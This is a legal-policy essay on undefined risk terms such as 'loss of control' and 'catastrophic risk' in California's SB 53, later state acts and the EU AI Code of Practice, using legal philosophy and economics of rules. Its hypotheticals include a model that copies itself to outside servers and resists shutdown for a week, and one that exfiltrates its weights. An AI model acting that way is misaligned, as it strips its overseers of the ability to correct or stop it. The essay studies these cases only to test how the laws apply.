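# Undefined risk terms in frontier-AI law and what they require of developers

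## Open texture, rules and standards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a small number of companies train them using very large amounts of computing power. In 2025 lawmakers began to regulate the severe harms these models might cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) has addressed similar risks since July 2025. Both set out duties that depend on risk terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". Some of these terms are loosely defined and others are not defined at all, so someone other than the drafters has to work out what they mean.

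The undefined term "loss of control" in SB 53 illustrates the difficulty. The act (reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of critical safety incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The phrase plainly has something to do with people losing the ability to direct, change or stop a model, but a developer deciding whether to report an accident needs a more precise definition.

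### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the underlying problem in "Verifiability" (1945), where he argued against a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means whatever would conclusively verify it. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example. Someone says there is a cat next door, and you go and look, stroke the animal and hear it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species, and no further fact about the animal would either. Waismann called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The English name, "open texture", came from William Kneale, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

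Shapiro and Roberts say a term has open texture if there could be some object for which neither the term's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the term applies. This definition concerns meaning but is easily confused with a point about evidence, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann himself for failing to keep the two apart. A developer that does not know what its model did should investigate, but investigation will not help a developer that knows exactly what the model did and still does not know whether to call it a loss of control.

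Waismann thought that tighter definitions could not remove open texture. Chemists seem to define gold precisely, for example, but a substance could pass all their tests and still emit some new sort of radiation. One reply is that science closes such gaps. Gold is now defined as the element with atomic number 79, and many philosophers hold that words for natural kinds refer to whatever division in nature scientists eventually find. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they observe that people classify things for a purpose, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. "Control" seems closer to the cook's kind of category, because how much control over a machine is enough depends on what one needs to do with it. A state official worried about mass casualties needs something different from an engineer fixing a product.

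The closest parallel to "loss of control" is another example that Shapiro and Roberts discuss, the philosopher Simon Blackburn's treatment of "mother". The word worked well as long as one woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and reared it. Once technology allowed three women to share those roles, the question of which was the real mother had no answer, because the word had developed when the roles went together. Control of a machine also combines several abilities. Whoever can steer a car can generally also stop it and have it altered, but with an AI model these abilities can separate. Its operators might be able to shut it down but unable to train some behaviour out of it. Or they might keep every technical power over it but depend on it so heavily that they dare not switch it off. In either case, the ordinary meaning of "control" doesn't settle whether they have lost it.

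The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought open texture into law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some features of the plain case, so the official who applies the rule must decide whether the resemblance is close enough. Hart regarded that decision as, in effect, a choice. He argued that it arises because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, which also leaves their aims incomplete. Legislators who ban cars have chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they have not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they never thought of the toy. A judge therefore cannot find that decision in the word "vehicle".

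Hart used "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, applying it even to bicycles, which were familiar by 1961. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's idea to cover the problems Waismann had in view. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects Hart's further claim that law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. Waismann's narrower sense is more useful for AI law because it identifies the problems caused by events nobody has yet seen.

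### Fuller's reply

Hart first published the park example in 1958, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) challenged the easy cases rather than the hard ones. Suppose local patriots want to mount a wartime truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from clear that the rule excludes it. Fuller concluded that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because we already see what the rule is for. A noisy car defeats the rule's purpose whether its makers wanted quiet or safety, so we don't notice that we considered the purpose.

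His second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two people. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger broke the law as worded, although the law was meant to prevent what the other person did.

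In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) agrees partly with Hart and partly with Fuller. He finds Fuller's station example better than the truck, because one might argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger in the station was plainly asleep. But he also thinks the examples undercut Fuller's theory that meaning depends on purpose and context. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule was for. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. On this view, words have meaning independently of a rule's purpose, as Hart held, and following that meaning sometimes gives a foolish result, as Fuller saw.

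Cases like both of Fuller's sleepers can arise under SB 53's reporting duty. Suppose a network cable works loose while a frontier model is operating a warehouse robot, and the robot breaks someone's arm. The operators lost control of the model in the sense in which drivers lose control of cars, and a person was hurt. Yet the legislature's stated reason for incident reports was to let government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a loose cable has little to do with that. A different model might copy itself to outside servers and resist every attempt to shut it down for a week without injuring anyone. That is much closer to what worried the legislature, but the clause on loss of control does not cover it, because the clause requires death or bodily injury. Fuller would not have let a judge delete that condition, because he accepted judicial creativity only within the structure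 of the statute.

Schauer points out that a phrase can have a plain meaning among specialists that differs from its ordinary one, as "speech" and "contract" do among lawyers. If AI engineers come to use "loss of control" in a settled technical sense, a court will have to decide whether the legislature meant that sense or the ordinary one, as when a driver loses control of a car.

In *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, a farmer fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because Parliament had wanted, among other things, to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage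 a road whatever they carry. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" meant but disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word, and the farmer learned whether the law covered his coop only after he had towed it.

### Five things that pass for vagueness

Critics of AI legislation often call its terms vague. The complaint covers at least five features of language, and they do not have the same remedy.

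A term is vague in the strict sense if it has borderline cases. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. A completely retrained model qualifies and one with a single typing error corrected in its instructions does not, but no particular extra hour of training turns an unmodified model into a modified one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the similar example of a car tyre, which never goes bald by losing one molecule of rubber. A drafter can remove this vagueness by setting a numerical threshold, though the threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain in their frontier AI frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. These frameworks set out how the developers assess and reduce severe risks.

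A phrase is ambiguous when it can have two distinct meanings. Part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If a user tricks a model into ignoring the developer's restrictions, and the model then does exactly what the user wants, it has evaded control if escaping either party is enough, but not if it must escape both. The drafter could resolve the ambiguity by adding the word "either" or "both".

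People also mistake generality for vagueness. The act's definition of "artificial intelligence model" is broad, but there is little doubt that it covers both a spam filter and the largest chatbot. A legislature that wants to cover less can add conditions, as California did with a threshold of computing power.

Evaluative terms call for a judgment of worth. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a statement that a developer made in good faith if it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Two people can agree on every fact about a statement and still disagree about whether it was reasonable, because they weigh those facts differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related problem with words such as "good" and "intelligent", which leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them. A legislature can list the factors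 to consider, but someone must still weigh them.

The phrase "loss of control" has open texture as well as ordinary borderline cases, such as a model that ignores a stop command for two seconds. A time limit would deal with the borderline cases. It would not settle whether operators have lost control if they can stop their model but are afraid to, or how to classify some arrangement between people and machines that nobody has yet thought of. As Waismann put it, in a passage that Shapiro and Roberts quote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can amend the definition only when an unforeseen case arises. This is a reason to expect less from definitions than their advocates promise, but a definition that handles every foreseeable accident is worth having even if it fails on an unforeseeable one.

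### When the law gets its content

Lawyers usually discuss the choice between precise and open wording as one between rules and standards. (A "standard" here is a kind of legal norm, not a technical standard published by an engineering body.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, both there and in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), so a flat ban on parking and a parking code with forty categories are both rules.

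Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as the model of a rule. A driver who goes faster breaks it, whatever the circumstances. "Drive safely" is a standard because what it requires depends on the road, weather and traffic.

Rules and standards differ in degree, however. A court may still have to decide whether a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has an excuse. The standard "drive safely" has some content before any court applies it, because driving blindfolded is clearly unsafe. It gains more once a court holds that driving on bald tyres is unsafe and later courts follow that decision, which then works as a rule for other drivers. Hart compared such precedents to regulations that an agency makes under delegated power.

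A single provision can combine a rule and a standard. The reporting duty in SB 53 has a 15-day deadline, which is a rule. But the 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and whether there has been one may depend on the meaning of "loss of control". By Kaplow's test, that phrase is largely a standard, even though it reads like the factual descriptions found in rules, because outside the clear cases it gets its content only when someone applies it. A developer that reads the phrase narrowly enough will conclude that the 15 days never started.

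Hart described two ways of filling in such open terms. A legislature can require "safe systems" of work and let an agency specify what that means for each industry, perhaps withholding penalties until the agency has done so. Or it can require reasonable care, leave individuals to judge what that means, and let a court correct them later. The duty to report a loss of control resembles the law of reasonable care, because the developer judges first. Hart thought the reasonable-care technique suited activities that, however varied, involve "familiar features of common experience". Careful driving is familiar to almost everyone, but very few people have any experience of controlling a frontier model, and most of those who do work for the companies under the duty.

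### Three claims about undefined terms

Three claims recur in arguments about undefined risk terms. The delegation claim is that vague terms leave interpretation to developers, who must apply them before any official does and who hold most of the facts. The minimal compliance claim is that a firm will pick the cheapest of several defensible readings and do no more than it requires. The adaptive enforcement claim, which is more favourable to open wording, is that regulators and courts can extend a term to new technology without waiting for the legislature because its application is not fixed in advance, as the English court extended "vehicle" to a chicken coop.

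These claims about vague law can all be true of one term, though people tend to present them as rivals, because they concern different people at different times. Suppose a developer decides that loss of control means a model running on computers the company cannot reach. A model on the company's own servers then fails to follow its operators' instructions for an hour, and someone is hurt. The developer files no report because its chosen definition doesn't require one. Two years later, the state learns of the accident and persuades a court that it involved a loss of control, wherever the model was running. The developer interpreted the term, used that interpretation to do the minimum, and later lost in court, all under the same statutory wording.

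Each claim could also be false, or true only to a small degree. A firm that cannot tell where a legal line lies may stay well back from it and report far more than it must. Delegation matters much less if officials promptly review the developer's reading than if they never see it. Legal theory gives some reason to worry that they won't see it. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, warned as early as 1930 that the disputes which reach a court are a tiny and unusual sample of the whole. When an incident stays out of sight, the developer's own reading of "loss of control" stands. Adaptive enforcement therefore depends on information that the state may not get if firms comply minimally, but a firm that expects a strict court in two years has a reason to read its duties broadly now.

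## What frontier-AI laws define and what they leave open

The operative part of SB 53 begins with twelve definitions, including "property" and "model weight" (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it doesn't define "loss of control". New York and Illinois have since copied the list almost word for word, and they don't define the term either. The EU's Code does, but its definition uses words that also need defining.

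### Numbers settle whom the laws cover

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a broad, adaptable, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. Both figures are rules in Kaplow's sense, because a company can usually tell whether it exceeds them before it starts training. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that the Code helps companies follow, as adopted presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has "high-impact capabilities", which bring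 the strictest duties for general-purpose models.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and disclose summaries of their risk assessments. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that conceals a fatal accident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

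Even the numerical thresholds can be unclear in practice. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers what happens if Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen, a downloadable model whose developer, Alibaba, has not disclosed how much computing power it used. SB 53 counts the original training run as well as later modifications, so Airbnb might become a frontier developer without being able to calculate the total. The act offers Airbnb a defence that Curl does not discuss. Its definition of a frontier developer, unlike the Illinois definition, refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that Alibaba's share should not count against Airbnb.

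Curl also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can rival the larger one's abilities with far less computing power and so stay below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

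The act provides a way to update these numbers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company could apply a definition before training begins, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders could verify the result. The legislature decides whether to adopt the recommendations. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make binding rules on these definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The required review doesn't cover "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control", and neither term would meet those criteria well.

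### How much of "catastrophic risk" is fixed

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

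The statute requires both the specified amount of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum mistakenly lists these as four alternatives, which would mean that a model that escaped its developer's control posed a catastrophic risk even if it could hurt nobody.

The definition sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm, but it sets none for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "material". Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance that its new model will help someone kill more than 50 people. The definition doesn't settle whether that risk is material. One company could set the threshold at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and they would write very different frameworks under the same definition.

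The act also leaves unclear what counts as a "single incident." If a model runs the same fraud against 2,000 companies and takes $600,000 from each, the losses total $1.2 billion, but they could count as one incident or 2,000. The exclusion for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model also requires judgment. It covers a recipe copied from a textbook, but may not cover a clear procedure that the model has pieced together from forty scattered papers.

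The list of conduct leaves out some disasters. Suppose a model running a power grid misreads its data and cuts off electricity to several hospitals, and 60 people die. No weapon or cyberattack is involved. The mistake isn't murder or assault, which generally require a guilty state of mind, and negligent killing isn't on the list. The deaths would meet the definition only if the model's mistake counts as "evading" control, a word that suggests something more than a mistake. But the legislature named "malfunctions" among the causes of catastrophic risk, so a court might stretch "evading" to cover one.

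### Losing control and evading it

SB 53 uses "loss of control" for events ranging from a mass disaster to an accident with a single victim. The legislature's opening findings list it with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk. Under the definition of a critical safety incident, however, a loss of control counts if it causes even one bodily injury.

The act does not explain how losing control relates to "evading the control" of a developer or user. If the two phrases mean the same thing, a loss of control requires the model to do something to escape, and the loose cable that made a warehouse robot break someone's arm would not count. If the legislature used different words because it meant different things, operators could lose control through their own carelessness, and the cable might count. The act supports both readings, so a developer that prefers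 to report less can argue for the narrow one.

The lack of a definition for "loss of control" also affects employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who disclose dangers, but it protects only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on ordinary equipment failures comes closer to qualifying if "loss of control" includes those failures. A narrower reading therefore protects fewer of the employees who could tell the state that their company interprets the term too narrowly.

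All three state acts could have used the Code's definition of loss of control, which was published two months before California's governor signed SB 53.

### The European terms

The AI Act's counterpart to catastrophic risk is "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reproduces the definition from Article 3(65). A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

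This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. It is broader than California's, since a model that discriminated against millions of job applicants might qualify without injuring anyone. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, models that copy themselves and unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

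Samwald and colleagues describe loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "or" suggests that losing any one of these abilities is enough, so operators who can shut a model down but cannot train a behaviour out of it would have lost control. The definition doesn't make clear whether the same is true of operators who keep all three abilities but depend on the model too heavily to switch it off.

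The word "reliably", which the Code does not define, causes more trouble. Current models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so if every failure counted, humans would already have lost control of all of them. If only a complete and permanent failure counted, the definition would exclude a model that obeyed nine shutdown commands out of ten, even though few people would say that humans controlled it. The definition also leaves open which "humans" must have lost the ability to shut down the model. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer shut down all the copies, but each person who downloads one can switch off their own copy.

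This looseness is less of a problem in the Code than it would be in SB 53. The Code uses the definition to identify a risk that companies must study in advance, and a company can study a doubtful case without classifying it. In SB 53 the phrase triggers a report with a deadline, so the developer has to decide whether a doubtful case qualifies.

Under the Code, whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on what happened, not on whether anyone lost control. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the Code's examples include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A signatory would probably have to report the self-copying model that SB 53's loss-of-control clause fails to cover.

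How much a signatory must do depends on the words "appropriate", "state of the art" and "acceptable". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk currently accept as best. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. These definitions therefore refer largely to the industry's current practices and research.

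That could push firms to do more or to do less. The Code calls for signatories to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so one company's improvement can raise the standard for the others. Curl describes the opposite effect in a different California law, which requires "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors. If courts judge reasonableness by industry practice, companies that know this have less reason to do more than their competitors.

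"Acceptable" matters most, because a company that signs the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company writes its own criteria, though the Code restricts their form. For loss of control, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must also add a safety margin and justify its choices. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, receives the company's framework without redactions. If a company wrote that a 1% chance of losing control was acceptable, the AI Office could object to the reasoning, but it would have no numerical limit in the Code to cite.

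### Which duty depends on which term

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table lists the terms those duties depend on, alongside the nearest provisions of the Code.

| Duty | Open terms in the state laws | Fixed parts of the state laws | Nearest terms in the Code |
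|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework (large developers) | "Catastrophic risk"; capability thresholds that the developer defines | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | "State-of-the-art" framework; "acceptable" risk |
| Assess risk (large developers) | "Catastrophic risk"; "adequacy" of safeguards | None | "Systemic risk"; "appropriate" methods and safety margin |
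| Disclose results (large developers) | "Catastrophic risk"; "substantially modified" model | Publication by the time of release; summaries on internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Report to the AI Office on why risks are "acceptable" |
| Report incidents (all frontier developers) | "Loss of control"; "catastrophic risk" | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Serious" incident; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
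| Make no misleading statements (all frontier developers) | "Materially" misleading; "reasonable under the circumstances" | None | No separate commitment |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too high | No such duty | None | "Acceptable" risk |

Most of the fixed parts are deadlines, which matter only once a developer has decided that an open term applies.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to comply with what it has written. No separate clause orders developers to run particular tests, so the duty to assess risk arises indirectly, through the framework. The developer's own definitions become enforceable against it, which gives it a reason to promise little. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish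 the new version with a justification, so it cannot quietly weaken a definition after an awkward test result. New York requires slightly more than California, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

The ban on misleading statements does little to correct a narrow definition. If a company openly defines "loss of control" narrowly and then accurately reports that it has had no such loss, it has probably not misled anyone who read the definition.

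None of the state laws forbids a developer to release a model because its risks are too high. New York's legislature first passed a version that prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but the amended act has no such prohibition. The state laws require a developer only to disclose its assessment and keep whatever promises it has made, whereas a company that signs the Code commits not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Although the state and EU rules require similar paperwork, this difference weakens a comparison in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, which presents the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set that draws American regulation towards the EU's AI Act.

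### Penalties and later state laws

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislature had originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The AI Act, as adopted, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary and has no fines of its own.

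Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The act does not penalize a developer simply for losing control of a model or for an injury the model causes, though the developer may be liable for the injury under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

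The act also leaves unclear how to count violations. If a developer fails to report one accident for a year, the state might count one violation or argue for more. New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty for one offence, failing to file a statement of the developer's ownership and contact details, but it is only $1,000.

New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois developers do not need a framework until January 1, 2028. Until 2027, SB 53 is the only one of the three acts in force.

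California's act gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The newer New York and Illinois acts give a developer 72 hours from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by continuing to investigate, but it makes no difference when the doubt is about the meaning of "loss of control" rather than the facts.

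New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules implementing the act. The office could presumably use that power to define "loss of control" without new legislation. Illinois instead requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks and disclosure, and may recommend improvements. But the act gives the auditor no official definition of loss of control to compare with the developer's.

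### Federal law and pending proposals

The United States had no federal frontier-AI statute in mid-November 2026. Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress wanted to regulate AI but would have to get a bill past a presidential veto. President Trump has tried to stop the states from acting on their own. An executive order of December 2025 led to a White House policy framework in March 2026, which called for a light federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state AI regulation. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two earlier attempts to pre-empt the states through Congress had failed. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed its act despite the administration's opposition.

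Some supporters of federal legislation also want it to replace the state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that any such law must pre-empt the states to avoid a costly patchwork. OpenAI has sought uniformity by endorsing the template that the three states share as the basis for a national one, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Any other states that copy the template will also copy its undefined terms.

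*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that California add minimum safety requirements, mandatory third-party oversight, a cap on AI self-improvement and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency. The plan is not yet law. Minimum requirements could replace some of the definitions that developers now write for themselves. A shutdown power would make the law's wording more important, because someone would have to decide during an event whether it counted as an emergency.

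A federal definition could also affect California without pre-empting state law. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting requirements in place of its own if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. If Congress or a federal agency defined loss of control, the office would have to compare that definition with a term that SB 53 leaves undefined.

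## Why legislators leave risk terms undefined

Legislators may leave a term undefined because a definition would be more trouble than it is worth, or because they cannot agree on one. Legal scholars have worked out the first explanation in detail. It fits frontier AI fairly well in general but fits the duty to report incidents much less well.

### Paying once or paying every time

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as an economic choice with costs on both sides. Kaplow later built on that idea to compare rules with standards. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what it should require. A standard costs less to create but more to use, because people must work out what it requires before they act, and a court must do so again when it judges them. Because that cost recurs with every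 use, rules suit situations that come up often.

If a precise definition of "loss of control" takes 10 units of effort to write, and leaving the phrase undefined takes none at first but adds 0.5 units each time someone has to apply it, the two approaches take equal effort after 20 applications. After that, the definition takes less. In general, a definition that takes F units to write and saves c units per application reduces total effort after F/c applications.

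That calculation assumes that the definition never goes out of date. If AI changes so fast that the legislature must rewrite the definition every year at full cost, it needs 20 applications a year to break even, rather than 20 in total. At five applications a year, a definition that lasts ten years costs 10 units and saves 25, while one rewritten annually costs 100 units over the decade and saves the same 25. A definition that lasts T years breaks even at F/(cT) applications a year, which is two if it lasts ten years and 40 if it lasts six months.

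Frontier AI has few developers, severe incidents are rare, and the technology changes quickly. All three favour leaving a risk term undefined. If ten developers each have one incident a year that arguably falls under the term, the term would be applied ten times a year, half the number needed to justify rewriting a definition annually. On these figures, California's legislators were right not to define "loss of control".

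The answer changes if applications include the decisions people make about their own conduct, as they do for Kaplow. A developer then applies the term whenever its staff look at a malfunction and decide not to report it. Suppose the ten developers each review 50 malfunctions a year and find one in ten hard to classify. Those 50 difficult applications a year cost 25 units, so even a definition that lasts a year is worth its cost of 10 units.

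A developer with many malfunctions to review will probably write an internal definition rather than start from scratch each time. If ten companies do this and each definition takes 10 units of work, they do 100 units of work to save the legislature 10. Each company may need less than 10 because it knows its own models, but it can also choose a definition that suits it.

In Kaplow's model, people are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. This matters a great deal if incidents are rare but severe. Suppose unclear wording leads a developer to keep quiet about one serious incident every five years, and the missed warning causes 100 units of public harm. The average loss is 20 units a year, twice the cost of rewriting the definition annually, even if nobody applies the term on any other occasion. The number of times a term is applied is therefore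 a poor guide to whether it should be defined when one mistake can do great harm. But a bad definition could also leave a serious incident unreported, so it matters whether drafters can write one that covers the right cases.

### A pilot's sixtieth birthday

The law professor Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), distinguishes three qualities that make a legal text usefully precise. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour that the policymaker wanted.

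His example is a law on when airline pilots must stop flying. One version bars pilots after their sixtieth birthday, as American regulations then did. It is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds safe pilots of 61 and may let dangerous pilots of 58 keep flying. Another version bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". That sounds congruent, but people will disagree about who poses such a risk. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately but would be laborious to use.

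The tables are also a rule, so comparing an open standard with only the birthday limit understates how well rules can work.

The same trade-offs arise with "loss of control". A legislature could require a report whenever a model injures someone after running for more than 60 seconds past a stop command. That duty would be easy to understand, but it would miss a model that hurt people before anybody tried to stop it, and it would cover a minor injury during a slow but routine shutdown. Drafters often try to improve an open term by listing factors to consider, such as the severity of the harm and the model's degree of independence. Diver thinks such lists add little transparency unless the text also explains what the factors mean and how much weight each has.

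Diver suggests measuring the three qualities with an experiment. Researchers would give people from the law's intended audience imaginary cases and ask them to apply the text. Agreement among the participants would measure transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He regards these measures as expensive and imperfect. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a legislature could test a draft on most of the relevant compliance staff in an afternoon.

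Diver, borrowing loosely from Ehrlich and Posner, groups the effects of precision under four headings: how well people comply, how often the law covers the wrong cases, how much the law costs to write, and how much it costs to apply. The importance of each effect varies with the subject. He expects precise wording for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and flexible or intricate wording where misclassifying a case would have very serious consequences.

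The first of those points favours a precise reporting duty, because a developer can easily conceal an incident that happens inside its own systems. The second is a weaker objection to precision in reporting duties than elsewhere in the law, because an unnecessary incident report takes some staff time, whereas an ill-fitting rule about how to make models safe could waste a lot of money or even increase the danger. A legislature could therefore accept a somewhat crude, over-inclusive definition for reporting while leaving the safety duties open.

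### When broad wording is easier to predict

Most lawyers expect rules to be more predictable than broad wording. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the usual advice that anyone who wants certainty in advance should generally choose a rule. It illustrates the debate with two American judges who disagreed about railway crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a driver's duty to stop and look was clear enough to turn into a rule. Benjamin Cardozo replied with situations in which stopping to look would be unwise.

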